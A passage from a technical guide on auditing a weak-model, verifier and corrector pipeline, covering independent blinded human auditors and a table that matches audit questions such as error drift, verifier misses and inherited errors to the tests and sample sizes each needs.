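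Using more than one auditor reduces random mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a benchmark on which at least two people labelled each answer and another person settled disagreements. If two auditors and a third who settles disagreements each independently overlook 10% of wrong answers, together they overlook only 2.8%. The improvement disappears if they all make the same mistakes, which is likely when an answer is fluent and confident or when the policy is unclear.

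Auditors should not see the verifier's verdict, the weak model's confidence or which version wrote the answer. For factual questions, they could look up the correct answer before reading the model's. Otherwise, a plausible but wrong explanation that the verifier accepted may mislead them too, and they would miss the errors the audit was meant to find.

### Which test answers which question

| Question | Comparison | Independent labels needed | Main confounder |
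|---|---|---|---|
| Has delivered error changed? | Random audits of two periods | About 1,180 per period for a rise from 12% to 16% | A change in the auditors' standards |
| What share of errors does the verifier miss? | Checked samples of accepted and rejected answers, weighted by group size | Enough accepted answers to include a few dozen errors | Checks prompted by complaints |
| What caused the drift? | Frozen and current weak models on old and new queries, with a pinned verifier and corrector | Labels on both models' answers; about 490 shared queries in the example above | Outdated probe labels, or probe queries in the training set |
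| Does the feedback loop do harm? | Arms trained on deferred queries, a fixed selection, random queries and nothing | A shared test set, graded for every arm and run | Different numbers of training examples |
| Has the weak model inherited natural errors? | Change in overlap with the corrector or verifier, and with an unrelated model | Correct answers to several thousand questions | Improvement that makes the weak model resemble all strong models |
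| Can the training recipe pass on an error? | Training sets with and without a planted error | None if a program can recognise the error | An error that the weak model already made |
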